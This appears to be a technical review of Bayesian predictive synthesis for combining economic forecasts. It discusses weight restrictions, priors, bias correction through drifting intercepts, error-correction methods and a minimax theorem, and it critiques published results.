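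Without trimming, the estimated weights did worse than equal weights in five of the six cases. The best fixed threshold was zero for inflation but below zero for GDP growth and unemployment. Radchenko and colleagues report that, with thresholds chosen from past data, the best of the five methods for each series improved on equal weights by more than 10 per cent for inflation, up to 20 per cent for GDP growth and more than 20 per cent for unemployment.

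Much of the gain did not require negative weights. Moving from a threshold of zero to one chosen from past data made almost no difference for inflation and little for GDP growth, so only the unemployment forecasts give real support for allowing negative weights. The larger gains in the last column depend on hindsight. Sixteen quarters of overlapping forecasts are also a small sample, and the improvements for inflation were not statistically significant. None of these combinations had an intercept, although the forecasters often all erred in the same direction. An intercept might have corrected part of that shared error and reduced the benefit of negative weights.

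### What each restriction costs

Trimming at zero is one of several ways to restrict the weights. Zou and colleagues find that tighter restrictions generally increase the combination's bias and reduce its variance. They also derive an upper limit on the expected squared error for convex weights. If each weight must be between 0 and 1 but the weights can have any sum, the main term of the limit is multiplied by the number of forecasts. There is no limit for free weights or for weights that only have to sum to one, so large errors are possible, though not necessarily likely.

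The table shows mean squared forecast errors (MSFEs) for weights from a regression, in two extreme cases from simulations with 10,000 observations each. In the left column, the predictors are normally distributed and each forecasting model uses different ones. In the right column, the predictors have very heavy tails and the models share many of them.

| Restriction on the weights | Normal, separate predictors | Heavy-tailed, shared predictors |
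|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 483.1 |
| Sum to one | 1.06 | 397.0 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | 1.02 | 22.6 |
| Convex | 6.18 | 28.7 |
| Squares sum to one | 3.85 | 25.7 |

Convex weights did worst in the left column because each model had information that the others lacked. The best combination adds such forecasts together, as with the wage and energy forecasters, which an average cannot do. Free weights failed badly in the right column even with 10,000 observations, but the distribution there has infinite variance, so this is a much harsher test than quarterly inflation. Weights between 0 and 1 with no restriction on their sum did well in both columns, which suggests that the sum of the weights deserves as much attention as their signs.

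Zou and colleagues also point out that a restriction on the weights is a kind of prior. Requiring convex weights amounts to a prior that gives all other weights zero probability. BPS instead uses a normal prior, which allows any weight but makes extreme ones unlikely.

### The prior and the discount factor

The prior for the coefficients in BPS is centered on equal weights, so a decision maker with no data uses the simple average of the forecasts. How far data move the coefficients depends on how informative the data are. Suppose the weights of two equally accurate forecasters sum to one, and the prior for the weight on forecaster 1 has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. After 40 quarters, the estimate from the data alone is −0.4. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.95, this estimate is about as uncertain as the prior, and the combined estimate is 0.04. If the correlation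 is 0.5, the data are much more precise, and the combined estimate is −0.34. Trimming would set the weight to zero in both cases, whereas the prior changes the estimate most when it is more likely to be due to chance.

A discount factor close to one helps keep the coefficients stable, but any discounting weakens the prior along with the old data. With a factor of 0.95, the prior retains 13 per cent of its original weight after 40 quarters and barely pulls the coefficients towards equal weights.

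Estimation error, however, never goes away. If the best coefficients were constant, an ordinary regression with a discount factor of 0.95 would estimate them about as precisely as 39 equally weighted quarters would, no matter how long the record is. With four agents and an intercept, this adds roughly 13 per cent to the error variance. A factor of 0.99 is equivalent to 199 quarters and adds about 2.5 per cent. The lower factor is worth using only if the agents' relative skill changes. McAlinn and West's settings for forecasts four quarters ahead keep the coefficients close to equal weights for a long time.

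### A restraint in the forecast variance

BPS also restrains its coefficients in a way that does not depend on the prior. The argument here is a derivation from the model, not a published test. If agent $j$ reports a normal density with mean $h_j$ and variance $H_j$, integrating out the latent states gives

$$y \sim N\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_j \theta_j h_j,\;\; v + \sum_j \theta_j^2 H_j\Big).$$

The coefficients enter the variance as squares, so large coefficients widen the forecast even when they have opposite signs and sum to one. Weights of −1/3 and 4/3 therefore added 2.22 to the forecast variance when the agents reported variances of 4 and 1, whereas equal weights would add only $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. For two near-duplicate agents that each report a variance of 1, weights of −5 and 6 contribute 61, against 0.5 for equal weights. A regression on point forecasts might produce −5 and 6 by chance.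 In BPS, such coefficients would spread the forecast so thinly that the outcomes would have very little density under it, so the posterior would give those coefficients almost no probability.

The restraint works mainly against coefficients of opposite sign. Suppose two agents report their error variances correctly, their errors are positively correlated, and the coefficients sum to one. The true variance of the combined error is then $\sum_j\theta_j^2H_j$ plus $2\theta_1\theta_2$ times the covariance of the errors. If both coefficients are positive, the true variance is larger than $\sum_j\theta_j^2H_j$, and the residual variance $v$ can make up the difference. If one coefficient is negative, the true variance is smaller than this sum, and $v$ cannot correct the difference because it can only add variance.

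This is a sensible safeguard when the opposite signs arise by chance, but it makes forecasts worse when the agents' errors really do cancel. The table uses the earlier example of agents with variances of 4 and 1 and an error correlation of 0.8. For each pair of coefficients, $v$ takes the value that maximizes the expected log score per period.

| Coefficients | Agents' contribution to variance | True error variance | Best $v$ | Expected log score |
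|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1.25 | 2.05 | 0.80 | −1.78 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.42 |
| −0.1 and 1.1 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0 | −1.39 |
| −1/3 and 4/3 | 2.22 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.50 |

The weights with the smallest squared error have a lower log score than the better agent alone. The compromise weights of −0.1 and 1.1 achieve about half of the possible reduction in squared error.

More data would not change this, because the restraint depends on the widths that the agents report, whereas a prior loses influence as evidence accumulates. If the same two agents reported variances of 0.4 and 0.1, weights of −1/3 and 4/3 would contribute only 0.22 to the forecast's variance, and a residual variance of 0.58 would bring the forecast to the correct width. But narrower reports also protect less against flukes. An agent who reports only a point forecast, which amounts to a variance of zero,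 adds no restraint.

### Combining many agents

When a survey has as many forecasters as quarters of usable data, a prior that starts at equal weights is not enough to keep the weights stable. Chernis studied two ways to make BPS workable with many agents. One uses shrinkage priors, like the one in the regression for euro-area growth. The other uses a factor model, which summarises the agents' latent states in a few common factors and regresses the outcome on them.

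Shrinkage priors produce sparse weights, with only a few agents having weights far from zero. A factor model produces dense weights, because every agent contributes a little to each factor. If all the agents had equal variances and were equally correlated, the main factor would be proportional to their simple average, so the factor model would come close to equal weights with an estimated slope and intercept. The factor model needs only a few coefficients. It is the natural choice if the agents differ mostly by noise, while shrinkage is better if a few agents have useful information that the rest lack.

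Chernis found that the sparse weights performed well across the exercises, which is some evidence against always defaulting to the simple average. However, the forecaster with the largest weight is not necessarily the best one, because when several forecasters are nearly identical, a shrinkage prior may give most of the weight to one of them almost arbitrarily.

The variance formula also implies that the two forms differ in how much they use the agents' densities. If 40 agents each report a variance of 1, together they contribute only $1/40 = 0.025$ to the forecast variance under equal weights. If they all report a variance of 4 instead, the contribution rises to 0.1. The width of the forecast then comes almost entirely from the residual variance, which reflects past errors and not the agents' current uncertainty. With a coefficient of 0.9 on a single agent, the same change raises that agent's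 contribution from 0.81 to 3.24.

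## How biased and overconfident models are corrected

Regression synthesis corrects its agents through the intercept, the coefficients and the residual variance. McAlinn and West derive these in a static version of the model, with a single outcome and no drift. In this version, the decision maker states in advance how each agent tends to err.

### From stated errors to a regression

The decision maker's prior for the outcome is normal with mean $f$ and variance $q$. The decision maker expects agent $j$'s latent state to have mean $f+b_j$ and variance $q s_j$, where $b_j$ is the agent's location bias and $s_j$ its scale bias. The matrix $M$ has these variances on its diagonal and the covariances between agents' states elsewhere. The vector $r$ holds each state's covariance with the outcome.

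The best coefficients minimise the variance of what the regression leaves unexplained, which is $q - 2\theta'r + \theta'M\theta$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $M\theta = r$, so

$$\theta = M^{-1}r, \qquad v = q - r'\theta .$$

The intercept then makes the forecast right on average:

$$\theta_0 = f - \sum_j \theta_j (f+b_j) = \Big(1-\sum_j\theta_j\Big) f - \sum_j \theta_j b_j .$$

If the agents report normal densities with means $h_j$ and variances $H_j$, the forecast variance is $v + \sum_j \theta_j^2 H_j$, as before, and the forecast mean becomes

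$$f + \sum_j \theta_j\,(h_j - f - b_j).$$

The decision maker subtracts each agent's expected bias from its forecast and responds to whatever surprise is left.

With two agents, this takes nine numbers: $f$, $q$, two location biases, two scale biases, the covariance between the agents, and each agent's covariance with the outcome. The regression needs only four: the intercept, two coefficients and the residual variance. McAlinn and West call these the effective parameters. The dynamic version estimates only these from data, not the individual agents' biases.

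### Two agents that forecast too high

Suppose two agents forecast inflation of 3.0 and 3.2 per cent on average, while outcomes centre on 2.0. The biases are 1.0 and 1.2. Let the outcome have variance 1, and let each latent state equal the outcome plus the agent's bias plus an independent error with variance 0.5. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1\\ 1 & 1.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

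which gives coefficients of 0.4 each and a residual variance of $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$. The intercept is $0.2 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 1.0 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = -0.48$.

If the agents' forecasts are their usual 3.0 and 3.2, the combined forecast is $-0.48 + 1.2 + 1.28 = 2.0$. If both forecasts are half a point higher, the combined forecast rises to 2.4. With reported variances of 0.25 each, the variance of the combined forecast is $0.2 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.28$.

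The intercept contains only the weighted sum of the agents' biases, so it doesn't distinguish a bias in one agent from a bias shared by all. If agent 1 had been 2.2 points too high and agent 2 unbiased, the intercept would still be −0.48. Correcting the sum is enough for forecasting while the coefficients stay constant. But if one agent is a point too high and another a point too low, no correction is needed when their coefficients are equal, and moving all the weight to the first agent requires an intercept of −1. The intercept may therefore have to drift when the agents' relative skill changes, even if their biases don't.

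Overlap between the agents enters through $M$. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and lets the agents' errors be correlated.

| Correlation of errors | Each coefficient | Intercept | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | −0.48 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Agent 1 alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the two agents together provide hardly more information than agent 1 alone, and the coefficients and the residual variance both reflect this. The intercept shrinks towards zero although both agents' forecasts are still at least a point too high. Less informative agents get smaller coefficients, so the forecast depends more on the prior mean of 2. This raises the intercept and offsets the downward bias correction, exactly so for agent 1 alone. An intercept near zero therefore does not show that the agents are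 unbiased.

### Errors that grow with the forecast

Some errors depend on the level of the forecast. Suppose an agent exaggerates every departure of inflation from 2 per cent by half, so that it forecasts 5 when inflation will be 4, and 0.5 when it will be 1. If inflation averages 2 per cent, these errors average zero, so an intercept alone cannot correct them. A coefficient of 2/3 with an intercept of 2/3 removes them: $2/3 + 2/3 \times 5 = 4$ and $2/3 + 2/3 \times 0.5 = 1$.

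An agent that reports only half of each departure needs a coefficient of 2, but convex weights cannot exceed 1. Random error lowers the best coefficient whether an agent understates or exaggerates. If the exaggerating agent's state also contains noise with variance 0.5, then $r = 1.5$ and $M = 2.75$, and the coefficient falls from 0.67 to 0.55.

### Densities that are too narrow or too wide

The variance $q s_j$ is the average variance of the agent's forecast densities plus the variance of their means from one forecast to the next. So $s_j$ is not a pure measure of overconfidence, as the name "scale bias" suggests. An agent with narrow densities whose means vary a lot can have the same $s_j$ as an agent with wide densities whose means are stable.

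The residual variance corrects overconfidence. If an agent's errors have a variance of 1 but its forecast variance is 0.25, a coefficient of 1 and a residual variance of 0.75 give the combined forecast the right variance. This works well when the agent's variance is too low by a fixed amount, and less well when it is too low by a fixed proportion. Suppose the true variance alternates between 1 and 4, and the agent's forecast variance is always a quarter of it. The constant residual variance with the best expected log score is about 1.49, which gives combined forecast variances of 1.74 and 2.49, too high in calm periods and much too low in turbulent ones. Letting the residual variance drift over time helps if each period lasts long enough for the estimate to adjust.

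Underconfidence is harder to correct because the residual variance cannot be negative. If a single agent's forecast has a variance of 4 but its errors have a variance of 1, a coefficient of 1 makes the combined forecast's standard deviation twice what it should be. A smaller coefficient narrows the combined forecast but makes it respond too little to changes in the agent's forecast.

Having several agents eases the problem, because their reported variances have little effect when the weight is spread among them. This is one reason regression synthesis can produce narrower densities than any of its agents. McAlinn and West found that BPS generally reduced the standard deviation of one-quarter inflation forecasts. They warn that this will not always happen, and their four-quarter forecasts became wider.

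### When the bias changes

Because the intercept drifts, it can track a changing bias. With the coefficients held fixed and a long record, the intercept moves each period by a share $1-\beta$ of the latest forecast error, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. With $\beta = 0.95$, it closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between it and the bias each quarter.

The table shows how much of a sudden, permanent bias of one point would remain after a given number of outcomes.

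| Discount factor | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

At 0.95, removing half of the bias takes about three and a half years. The correction is slow because the model assumes a random walk with small steps, so it treats one large miss as mostly noise. The intercept tracks gradual change better, but it still lags. If the bias grows by 0.02 points a quarter, the forecast settles 0.4 points behind.

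A decision maker who knows that conditions have changed can adjust the synthesis before new data arrive. McAlinn and West point out that the sequential set-up lets users change the current distribution of the parameters or the discount factors themselves. For instance, after a statistical office changes how it measures inflation, a user could widen the distribution of the intercept for a single quarter so that the next few errors shift the intercept substantially.

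### Intercept or coefficients

If the agents' forecasts stay close to 3 while inflation stays close to 2, two explanations fit the data equally well. The forecasts may be one point too high, which requires an intercept of −1 and coefficients that sum to one, or they may be 50 per cent too high, which requires an intercept of zero and coefficients that sum to 2/3. Both corrections turn 3 into 2, but if the agents then forecast 6, the first gives 5 and the second gives 4.

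Only variation in the forecasts can separate the intercept from the coefficient. In a regression on a single forecast with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimates of the two have a correlation of −0.99. With a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is −0.83. Discounting makes them harder to separate because it removes earlier periods, when the forecasts may have been quite different.

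When the data carry little information, the prior largely determines how a correction is divided between the intercept and the agents' coefficients, and the division depends on the units of measurement. McAlinn and West's prior for one-quarter forecasts gives the intercept and every coefficient the same variance. After a forecast misses, each therefore changes the next forecast in proportion to the square of its predictor, which is 1 for the intercept. If an analyst records two agents' inflation forecasts in per cent, as 3.0 and 3.2, the intercept supplies $1/(1+9+10.24)$, or 5 per cent, of the first correction. If the analyst records the same forecasts as 0.030 and 0.032, the intercept supplies 99.8 per cent. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, and an analyst can reduce it by subtracting a typical inflation rate from the forecasts and the outcomes before fitting.

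Johnson and colleagues found that the intercept made up less of the forecast when they used a more informative prior for the coefficients of forecasters new to the European Central Bank's survey.

### What a growing intercept means

*Predicting COVID-19 hospitalisation using a mixture of Bayesian predictive syntheses* (2023) interprets the intercept as the inadequacy of the agent models because it captures the part of the outcome they do not predict. McAlinn and West interpret it similarly but more cautiously.

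The static formula shows that this reading covers two different failures, shared bias and loss of information. In the example, a larger shared bias makes the intercept more negative, but the agents are still useful after a correction. If the agents instead lost all their information about inflation, the coefficients would fall to zero and the intercept would rise to 2, the average outcome, and the decision maker might as well ignore the agents. If the intercept moves while the coefficients stay the same size, bias is the more likely cause.

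Different combinations of intercept and coefficients can produce the same forecast, so it also helps to compare the combined forecast with the simple average of the agents' forecasts. A persistent gap means that the regression is overriding the agents' forecasts, whether through the intercept or the coefficients. In either case the remedy is to find better agents, because an intercept contains no information about the future beyond what past errors reveal.

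### Errors that the regression leaves in place

*Bayesian Predictive Synthesis for Dynamic Networks* studies a related model that predicts the probability of links in a network. The paper proves that when no agent is correct, the best-fitting intercept makes the average error zero and the coefficients make the errors uncorrelated with the agents' signals. The predicted probabilities can still be too high in one range and too low in another. Regression synthesis for inflation has the same weakness, because it can remove a straight-line pattern in the errors but not a curved one.

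BPS can also reproduce an error in the shape of the agents' distributions. If inflation will be either 1 or 5 per cent, depending on an election, but the agents' densities are normal and centred on 3, the BPS density will be too. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the normal specification may be too restrictive for cases far from normal.

The combination can even lose a shape that every agent has right. Suppose two agents both report that inflation will be close to 1 or close to 5, with equal chances, and each has a coefficient of one half. BPS draws their latent states independently, so half the time one state is near 1 and the other is near 5, and their average is near 3. The forecast then puts about half its probability around 3, where both agents put almost none. A linear pool would have kept the two peaks. BPS can also reduce skewness that the agents share. If four agents report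 densities with the same variance and the same skew towards high inflation, the equally weighted sum of their states is only half as skewed, and the residual variance reduces the skewness further. The combined forecast therefore indicates the risk of high inflation less strongly than any of the agents' forecasts.

No combination of forecasts can predict a shock that none of the agents foresaw. The residual variance is estimated from past errors, so it accounts for surprises of similar size and increases only after a larger one has occurred. If the latent states were known and the data record were long, a forecast error of four standard deviations would raise the estimated residual variance by 15 per cent with a discount factor of 0.99, and by 150 per cent with a factor of 0.9.

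### Adding back part of the last error

A far simpler correction needs no regression at all. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, take an ordinary combination, such as the simple average, and add a fraction of its latest error:

$$\tilde f_{t+1} = f_{t+1} + \gamma\,(y_t - f_t),$$

where $f_t$ is the uncorrected combination for period $t$. They recommend starting with $\gamma = 0.5$. Diebold had pointed out in 1988 that the errors of combined forecasts are often correlated over time, but few researchers followed this up.

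The first illustration uses the airline data with which Bates and Granger started the field. Two forecasts of passenger miles flown in 1953 had MSFEs of 196 and 188, and their average had an MSFE of 150. The errors of the average had a correlation of about 0.54 from one month to the next. Adding half of the last error to each new average reduced the MSFE to 103, a larger proportional reduction than combining gave. In general, adding a fraction $\gamma$ of the last error multiplies the error variance by $1+\gamma^2-2\gamma\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between successive errors. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the correction therefore reduces the variance only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.25.

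Liu and Vasnev's main test uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to mid-2025, or from 1981 for consumer prices. The table shows the root mean squared error of the corrected average divided by that of the simple average, for forecasts one quarter ahead with $\gamma = 0.5$, excluding 2020–2022. A value below 1 means the correction reduced the error. The correction uses a different error in each column.

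| | Last quarter's error | Estimate of last quarter's error | Latest published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

No forecaster could have achieved the large gain in the first column, because the formula requires the error for the current quarter, and that quarter's statistics do not exist when the survey goes out. The second column replaces the missing outcome with the forecasters' estimate of the current quarter, and the third uses the most recent error available at the time. Most of the gain then disappears. Smaller values of $\gamma$ avoid most of the harm but bring little benefit outside unemployment. Inflation after the pandemic is an exception. From 2022 to mid-2025, the correction reduced the error for consumer prices by about 10 per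 cent with either substitute, although that period has only 14 quarters. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the best fixed $\gamma$ reduced the error by no more than 3 per cent over the full period, even with the latest error known.

With 2020–2022 included, the correction made unemployment forecasts 16 per cent worse because it carried the pandemic's very large one-off errors into the next quarter. A drifting intercept with a discount factor of 0.95 would have carried over only a twentieth of each error.

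The BPS intercept works better than Liu and Vasnev's correction against lasting bias, but worse against errors that last a few quarters. With fixed coefficients, the intercept is a weighted average of all past errors, with 5 per cent of the weight on the latest one. For the agents that forecast 3.0 and 3.2 when inflation is 2.0, Liu and Vasnev's formula immediately moves the average from 3.1 to 2.55 but leaves it there, whereas the intercept eventually removes the whole bias. If the errors have no lasting bias but a correlation of 0.54 between neighbouring periods, the intercept cuts the MSFE by about 3 per cent and Liu and Vasnev's correction cuts it by 29 per cent. The intercept does little in this case because the regression in BPS assumes independent residuals. A decision maker can also apply Liu and Vasnev's correction to BPS itself.

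Correcting the combined forecast also seems better than correcting each agent's forecast. In a smaller exercise with six unemployment forecasters, adding half of the last error to their average forecast roughly halved its MSFE, although the correction again used errors that were not yet public. A method that adjusted each forecaster separately before averaging did 21 per cent worse than no correction. Liu and Vasnev attribute this partly to the number of quantities the method has to estimate. The result favours the single intercept in BPS over separate bias terms.

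It is an open question how much of the benefit of BPS a corrected average could capture. McAlinn and West say they did not separate the contributions of the intercept, the discounting and the dependence between agents, and neither they nor Johnson and colleagues included a corrected average among their benchmarks. The survey results allow a rough calculation. Over 57 quarters, Johnson and colleagues' version of BPS had a root mean squared error 8 per cent below that of equal weights, and its total log score was about 33 higher. For normal forecasts of the right width, an 8 per cent smaller error adds only 0.083 to the log score per quarter, or about 5 in total. Most of the other 28 points must come from better widths, which correcting the centre cannot provide. A fair benchmark for BPS would therefore be a simple average with part of its last error added back and a variance estimated from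 its own past errors.

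## What is proved when every model is wrong

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) has a guarantee only if one of the models is true. Takanashi and McAlinn (2019), in *Equivariant online predictions of non-stationary time series*, offer a guarantee for BPS when every model is wrong. They consider a regression on the agents' forecasts whose coefficients follow a random walk and start from a flat prior, which favours no value. Under their theorem, no other forecasting rule has a smaller worst-case error than this regression, where error means divergence from the best linear combination of the same forecasts. They call the result exact because it holds in samples of any size.

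The paper's claim has changed between versions. The first, *Predictive properties of forecast combination, ensemble methods, and Bayesian predictive synthesis*, argued that under mild conditions, BPS with a dynamic regression has an expected squared error no higher than any linear combination's. A later version replaced this with the worst-case result. The current version, from June 2023, proves the worst-case result for random-walk regressions on any predictors, allows for an unknown residual variance, and treats BPS as an extension.

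### Risk and the worst case

In the theorem, a forecast's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log score from forecasting with one density when outcomes follow another. A forecast depends on past data, which are partly random, so the risk of a forecasting rule is this loss averaged over possible past data. The risk usually depends on the unknown parameters. A minimax rule minimizes the highest risk over all parameter values.

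Suppose a forecaster sees one draw $x$ from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and variance 1, and must forecast a second. With a flat prior on $\mu$, the forecast is normal with mean $x$ and variance 2, and its risk is $\tfrac12\log 2 = 0.347$ whatever $\mu$ is. With a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the forecast has mean $x/2$ and variance 1.5, and its risk is $0.119 + \mu^2/12$.

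| True mean $\mu$ | Risk, flat prior | Risk, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.347 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 0.347 | 2.203 |

The normal prior does better when $\mu$ lies within 1.65 of zero, which someone using that prior considers 90 per cent probable, but its risk has no upper limit.

No rule has a worst-case risk below 0.347. A rule's worst-case risk is at least as high as its average risk over any prior for $\mu$, and the Bayes rule for that prior has the lowest average risk of all rules. The Bayes rule's average risk is therefore a lower bound on every rule's worst case. For normal priors with variances of 1, 10 and 100, this bound is 0.203, 0.323 and 0.344, and it approaches 0.347 as the variance grows. George, Liang and Xu (2006) prove the normal case this way in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss*, and Takanashi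 and McAlinn use the same approach for time series.

### The argument for a changing regression

Takanashi and McAlinn begin by splitting the change in the outcome into three parts:

$$y_{t+1} - y_t = a_{t+1} + \sum_{j} \theta^*_{j,t+1}\,\Delta x_{jt} + \Delta z_{t+1}.$$

The drift $a_{t+1}$ is movement that the agents do not capture. The sum is the best linear combination of the changes in their forecasts, with coefficients that may differ in every period. The remainder $\Delta z_{t+1}$ is unpredictable from past data and uncorrelated with the surprises in the agents' forecasts. The split comes from mathematical finance and requires finite variances, but no agent has to be right. If every agent ignores oil prices, for example, the part of their effect that moves with the agents' forecasts goes into the coefficients, a lasting effect goes into the drift, and the rest goes into the remainder.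 When outcomes and forecasts are jointly normal, a regression of the outcome on the forecasts themselves splits the outcome in the same way, with an intercept in place of the drift.

The next step shows that the risk is the same for all values of the drift, the coefficients and the remainder's scale. If 10 points are added to every past outcome and to the next one, the intercept of the best combination rises by 10. So does the centre of the regression's forecast, because the flat prior gives every level equal weight and a random walk's steps do not depend on its current level. The divergence between the two densities is unchanged. Changing the units from per cent to basis points also leaves it unchanged, provided the prior for the residual variance $v$ is proportional to $1/v$. To prove the general case, Takanashi and McAlinn subtract the whole mean of the best combination from every outcome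 and divide by the remainder's scale, which turns any parameter values into an intercept and coefficients of zero and a scale of one.

Finally, they replace the flat prior with normal priors of growing variance, and make a similar approximation for the residual variance. The average risks of the resulting Bayes rules converge to the risk of the flat-prior rule. Because that risk is constant, the flat-prior rule is minimax, as in the example with one observation.

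### Stationary coefficients and missing intercepts

The proof fails if the coefficients are stationary, meaning that they tend to return to a fixed level. Suppose the model assumes that each period's intercept is 0.9 times the last one plus noise. As the flat prior's influence fades, the model pulls its estimate of the intercept towards zero. If the true intercept stays at 10, the forecast uses an intercept of at most 9, and if it stays at 100, at most 90. The error grows in proportion to the intercept, so the worst-case risk is infinite. With constant coefficients and a flat prior, nothing pulls the estimates towards a known value, so the risk does not depend on the coefficients' values.

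Equal weights and BMA fail for the simpler reason that they have no term for the drift. If the best combination is centred 10 points above the agents' average and both densities have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is $10^2/2 = 50$. At 100 points it is 5,000. Takanashi and McAlinn conclude that BPS is theoretically better than all such combinations under this criterion.

That conclusion depends on letting the drift grow without limit while the agents' forecasts stay fixed. Most forecasting models respond when inflation rises, so an average of their forecasts will rise too. The agents' shared bias remains, which can hurt accuracy but is rarely as large as 100 points. A simple average with a drifting intercept would also have a finite worst case against unlimited drift, though not against unlimited coefficients.

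### From point forecasts to densities

The main theorem treats the agents' forecasts as known numbers. The current version of the paper adds a short proof for agents that report densities. Given any set of latent states, the risk is the same constant as in the main theorem. Averaging both the forecast and the benchmark over the latent states cannot increase the divergence between them, so the risk of BPS is at most that constant.

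A minimax claim requires both this bound and a proof that no other rule has a lower worst case. The short proof does not rule out such a rule when the forecasts have reported variances $H_j$. The variance of the best synthesis then contains the terms $\theta_j^2H_j$, so shifting the data no longer removes the coefficients from the problem. The proof also treats past latent states as known, whereas the Gibbs sampler infers them. The claim is therefore better supported for regressions on point forecasts than for BPS itself. *Bayesian Spatial Predictive Synthesis* (2022) states a parallel theorem for data from different locations, under a suitable class of priors.

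### How much the theorem guarantees

The benchmark is the best linear synthesis of the available agents, which may itself forecast poorly. Suppose all the agents lack a variable that would have reduced the remainder's variance from 4 to 1. Omitting it lowers the log score by $\tfrac12\log 4 = 0.69$ per period, and the risk in the theorem does not include this loss. If the agents' forecasts contain no information about the outcome, the benchmark is an intercept plus noise.

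The theorem also offers no protection against sudden breaks. The proof shifts the past outcomes along with the next one, so past data always contain evidence of the drift. In the example with one observation, if the mean jumps by $b$ after the forecaster has seen $x$, the flat-prior forecast has a risk of $0.347 + b^2/4$, and no rule can keep the risk bounded over all possible jumps. *Forecasting Non-Stationary Processes, and Estimating Their Parameters*, a set of research notes, explains that an adversary can reverse any trend as soon as the forecaster has established it. A theorem must therefore either limit the process or guarantee only relative success, and Takanashi and McAlinn's does some of each.

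The theorem requires $W_t$, the variance matrix of the coefficients' steps, to describe how the coefficients really move, because its comparison with Bayes rules works only if the data behave as the model assumes. Suppose the true intercept never moves, there are no agents, and the record is long. A discount factor of 0.95 then gives a risk of about 0.013 at every value of the intercept, while a factor of 0.99 gives 0.0025. Both risks are constant, but the rule with the higher risk cannot be minimax. Takanashi (2020), a seminar abstract about the joint work, lists $W_t$ as known. That is a strong condition for a theorem about misspecified models, and it prevents the theorem from helping a decision maker choose a discount factor.

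The regression also assumes normal errors, and Takanashi and McAlinn acknowledge that a better description of the remainder could improve on their rule. They defend normality as an approximation over short intervals, but that is less convincing for quarterly data. Their proof covers one-step-ahead forecasts of a single series, and they leave the multivariate case to future work.

They also argue that a model should at least be minimax to be worthwhile. The normal prior in the example fails this standard, although it has lower risk than the flat prior wherever its user expects $\mu$ to be. The proper priors in their own applications fail too, since every proper prior gives more weight to some region of the parameter space. The difference soon becomes small as observations accumulate. At $\mu = 5$, the normal prior's risk falls from 2.203 after one observation to 0.019 after 40, when the flat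 prior's is 0.012.

A minimax rule can even be worse than another rule at some parameter values and better at none. Takanashi and McAlinn (2026), in *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models*, study when this happens to flat-prior forecasts of a quantity with an unknown location. If the distribution has finite variance, no rule improves on the flat prior everywhere in one or two dimensions, but some rule does in three or more. The improved rule is also minimax, as *Markov potential priors for prediction in Gamma models* (2026) points out for a related problem, so minimaxity does not single out one forecast. These results do not cover BPS directly, but a regression with four agents has five coefficients, and a prior that pulls them towards equal weights might well do better than a flat one.

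*Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) proves that, as the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values whose forecast is closest to the true process in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This requires a synthesis function with a fixed set of parameters and some regularity conditions. BMA converges on the closest single agent, whereas BPS converges on the closest synthesis, which is at least as close if the synthesis family includes each agent on its own. The theorem does not cover coefficients that keep drifting.

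### A simulation with an omitted variable

Takanashi and McAlinn test BPS on artificial data in which the outcome depends on an intercept, four predictors and noise. The intercept and the four coefficients follow random walks, and the size of the noise also drifts. One agent uses predictors 1 and 3, and the other uses predictors 2 and 3. Neither uses predictor 4, so both are misspecified, and their errors overlap. Each of the 100 simulations has 50 periods for training and 300 for evaluation.

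The table compares equal weights and BMA with BPS. An MSFE ratio above 1 and a negative LPDR both favour BPS.

| Periods evaluated | MSFE ratio, equal weights | MSFE ratio, BMA | LPDR, equal weights | LPDR, BMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.47 | 1.44 | −16.9 | −16.2 |
| 200 | 1.58 | 1.56 | −39.1 | −37.7 |
| 300 | 1.76 | 1.74 | −69.5 | −67.3 |

An earlier version also included Mallows averaging, which chooses weights to minimise an estimate of the squared error. It did about as badly as equal weights.

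According to the published text, BPS cut the MSFE by at least half, but the ratios in the table imply a cut of 32 to 43 per cent relative to equal weights. The claim of at least half fits the earlier version, which reported an MSFE of 0.00131 for BPS and 0.00296 for equal weights after 100 periods. The log scores are the same in both versions and agree better with the smaller gain. For normal forecasts of the right width, an MSFE ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a gain of about 19 points in log score over 100 periods, and a ratio of 2.26 to about 41. There is also a problem with the noise, which as described has a variance of about 0.01. No forecast could reach an MSFE of 0.00131 against noise that large, so either the description or the figures must contain a mistake.

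The direction of the result is plausible because the design suits BPS. The true intercept drifts, and BPS is the only combination method in the comparison with a drifting intercept. In the design as described, the intercept's variance after 100 periods is about 100 times the variance that the omitted predictor adds to the outcome. The simulation therefore mainly tests correction for drift, and a simple average with a drifting intercept would have been a stronger benchmark.

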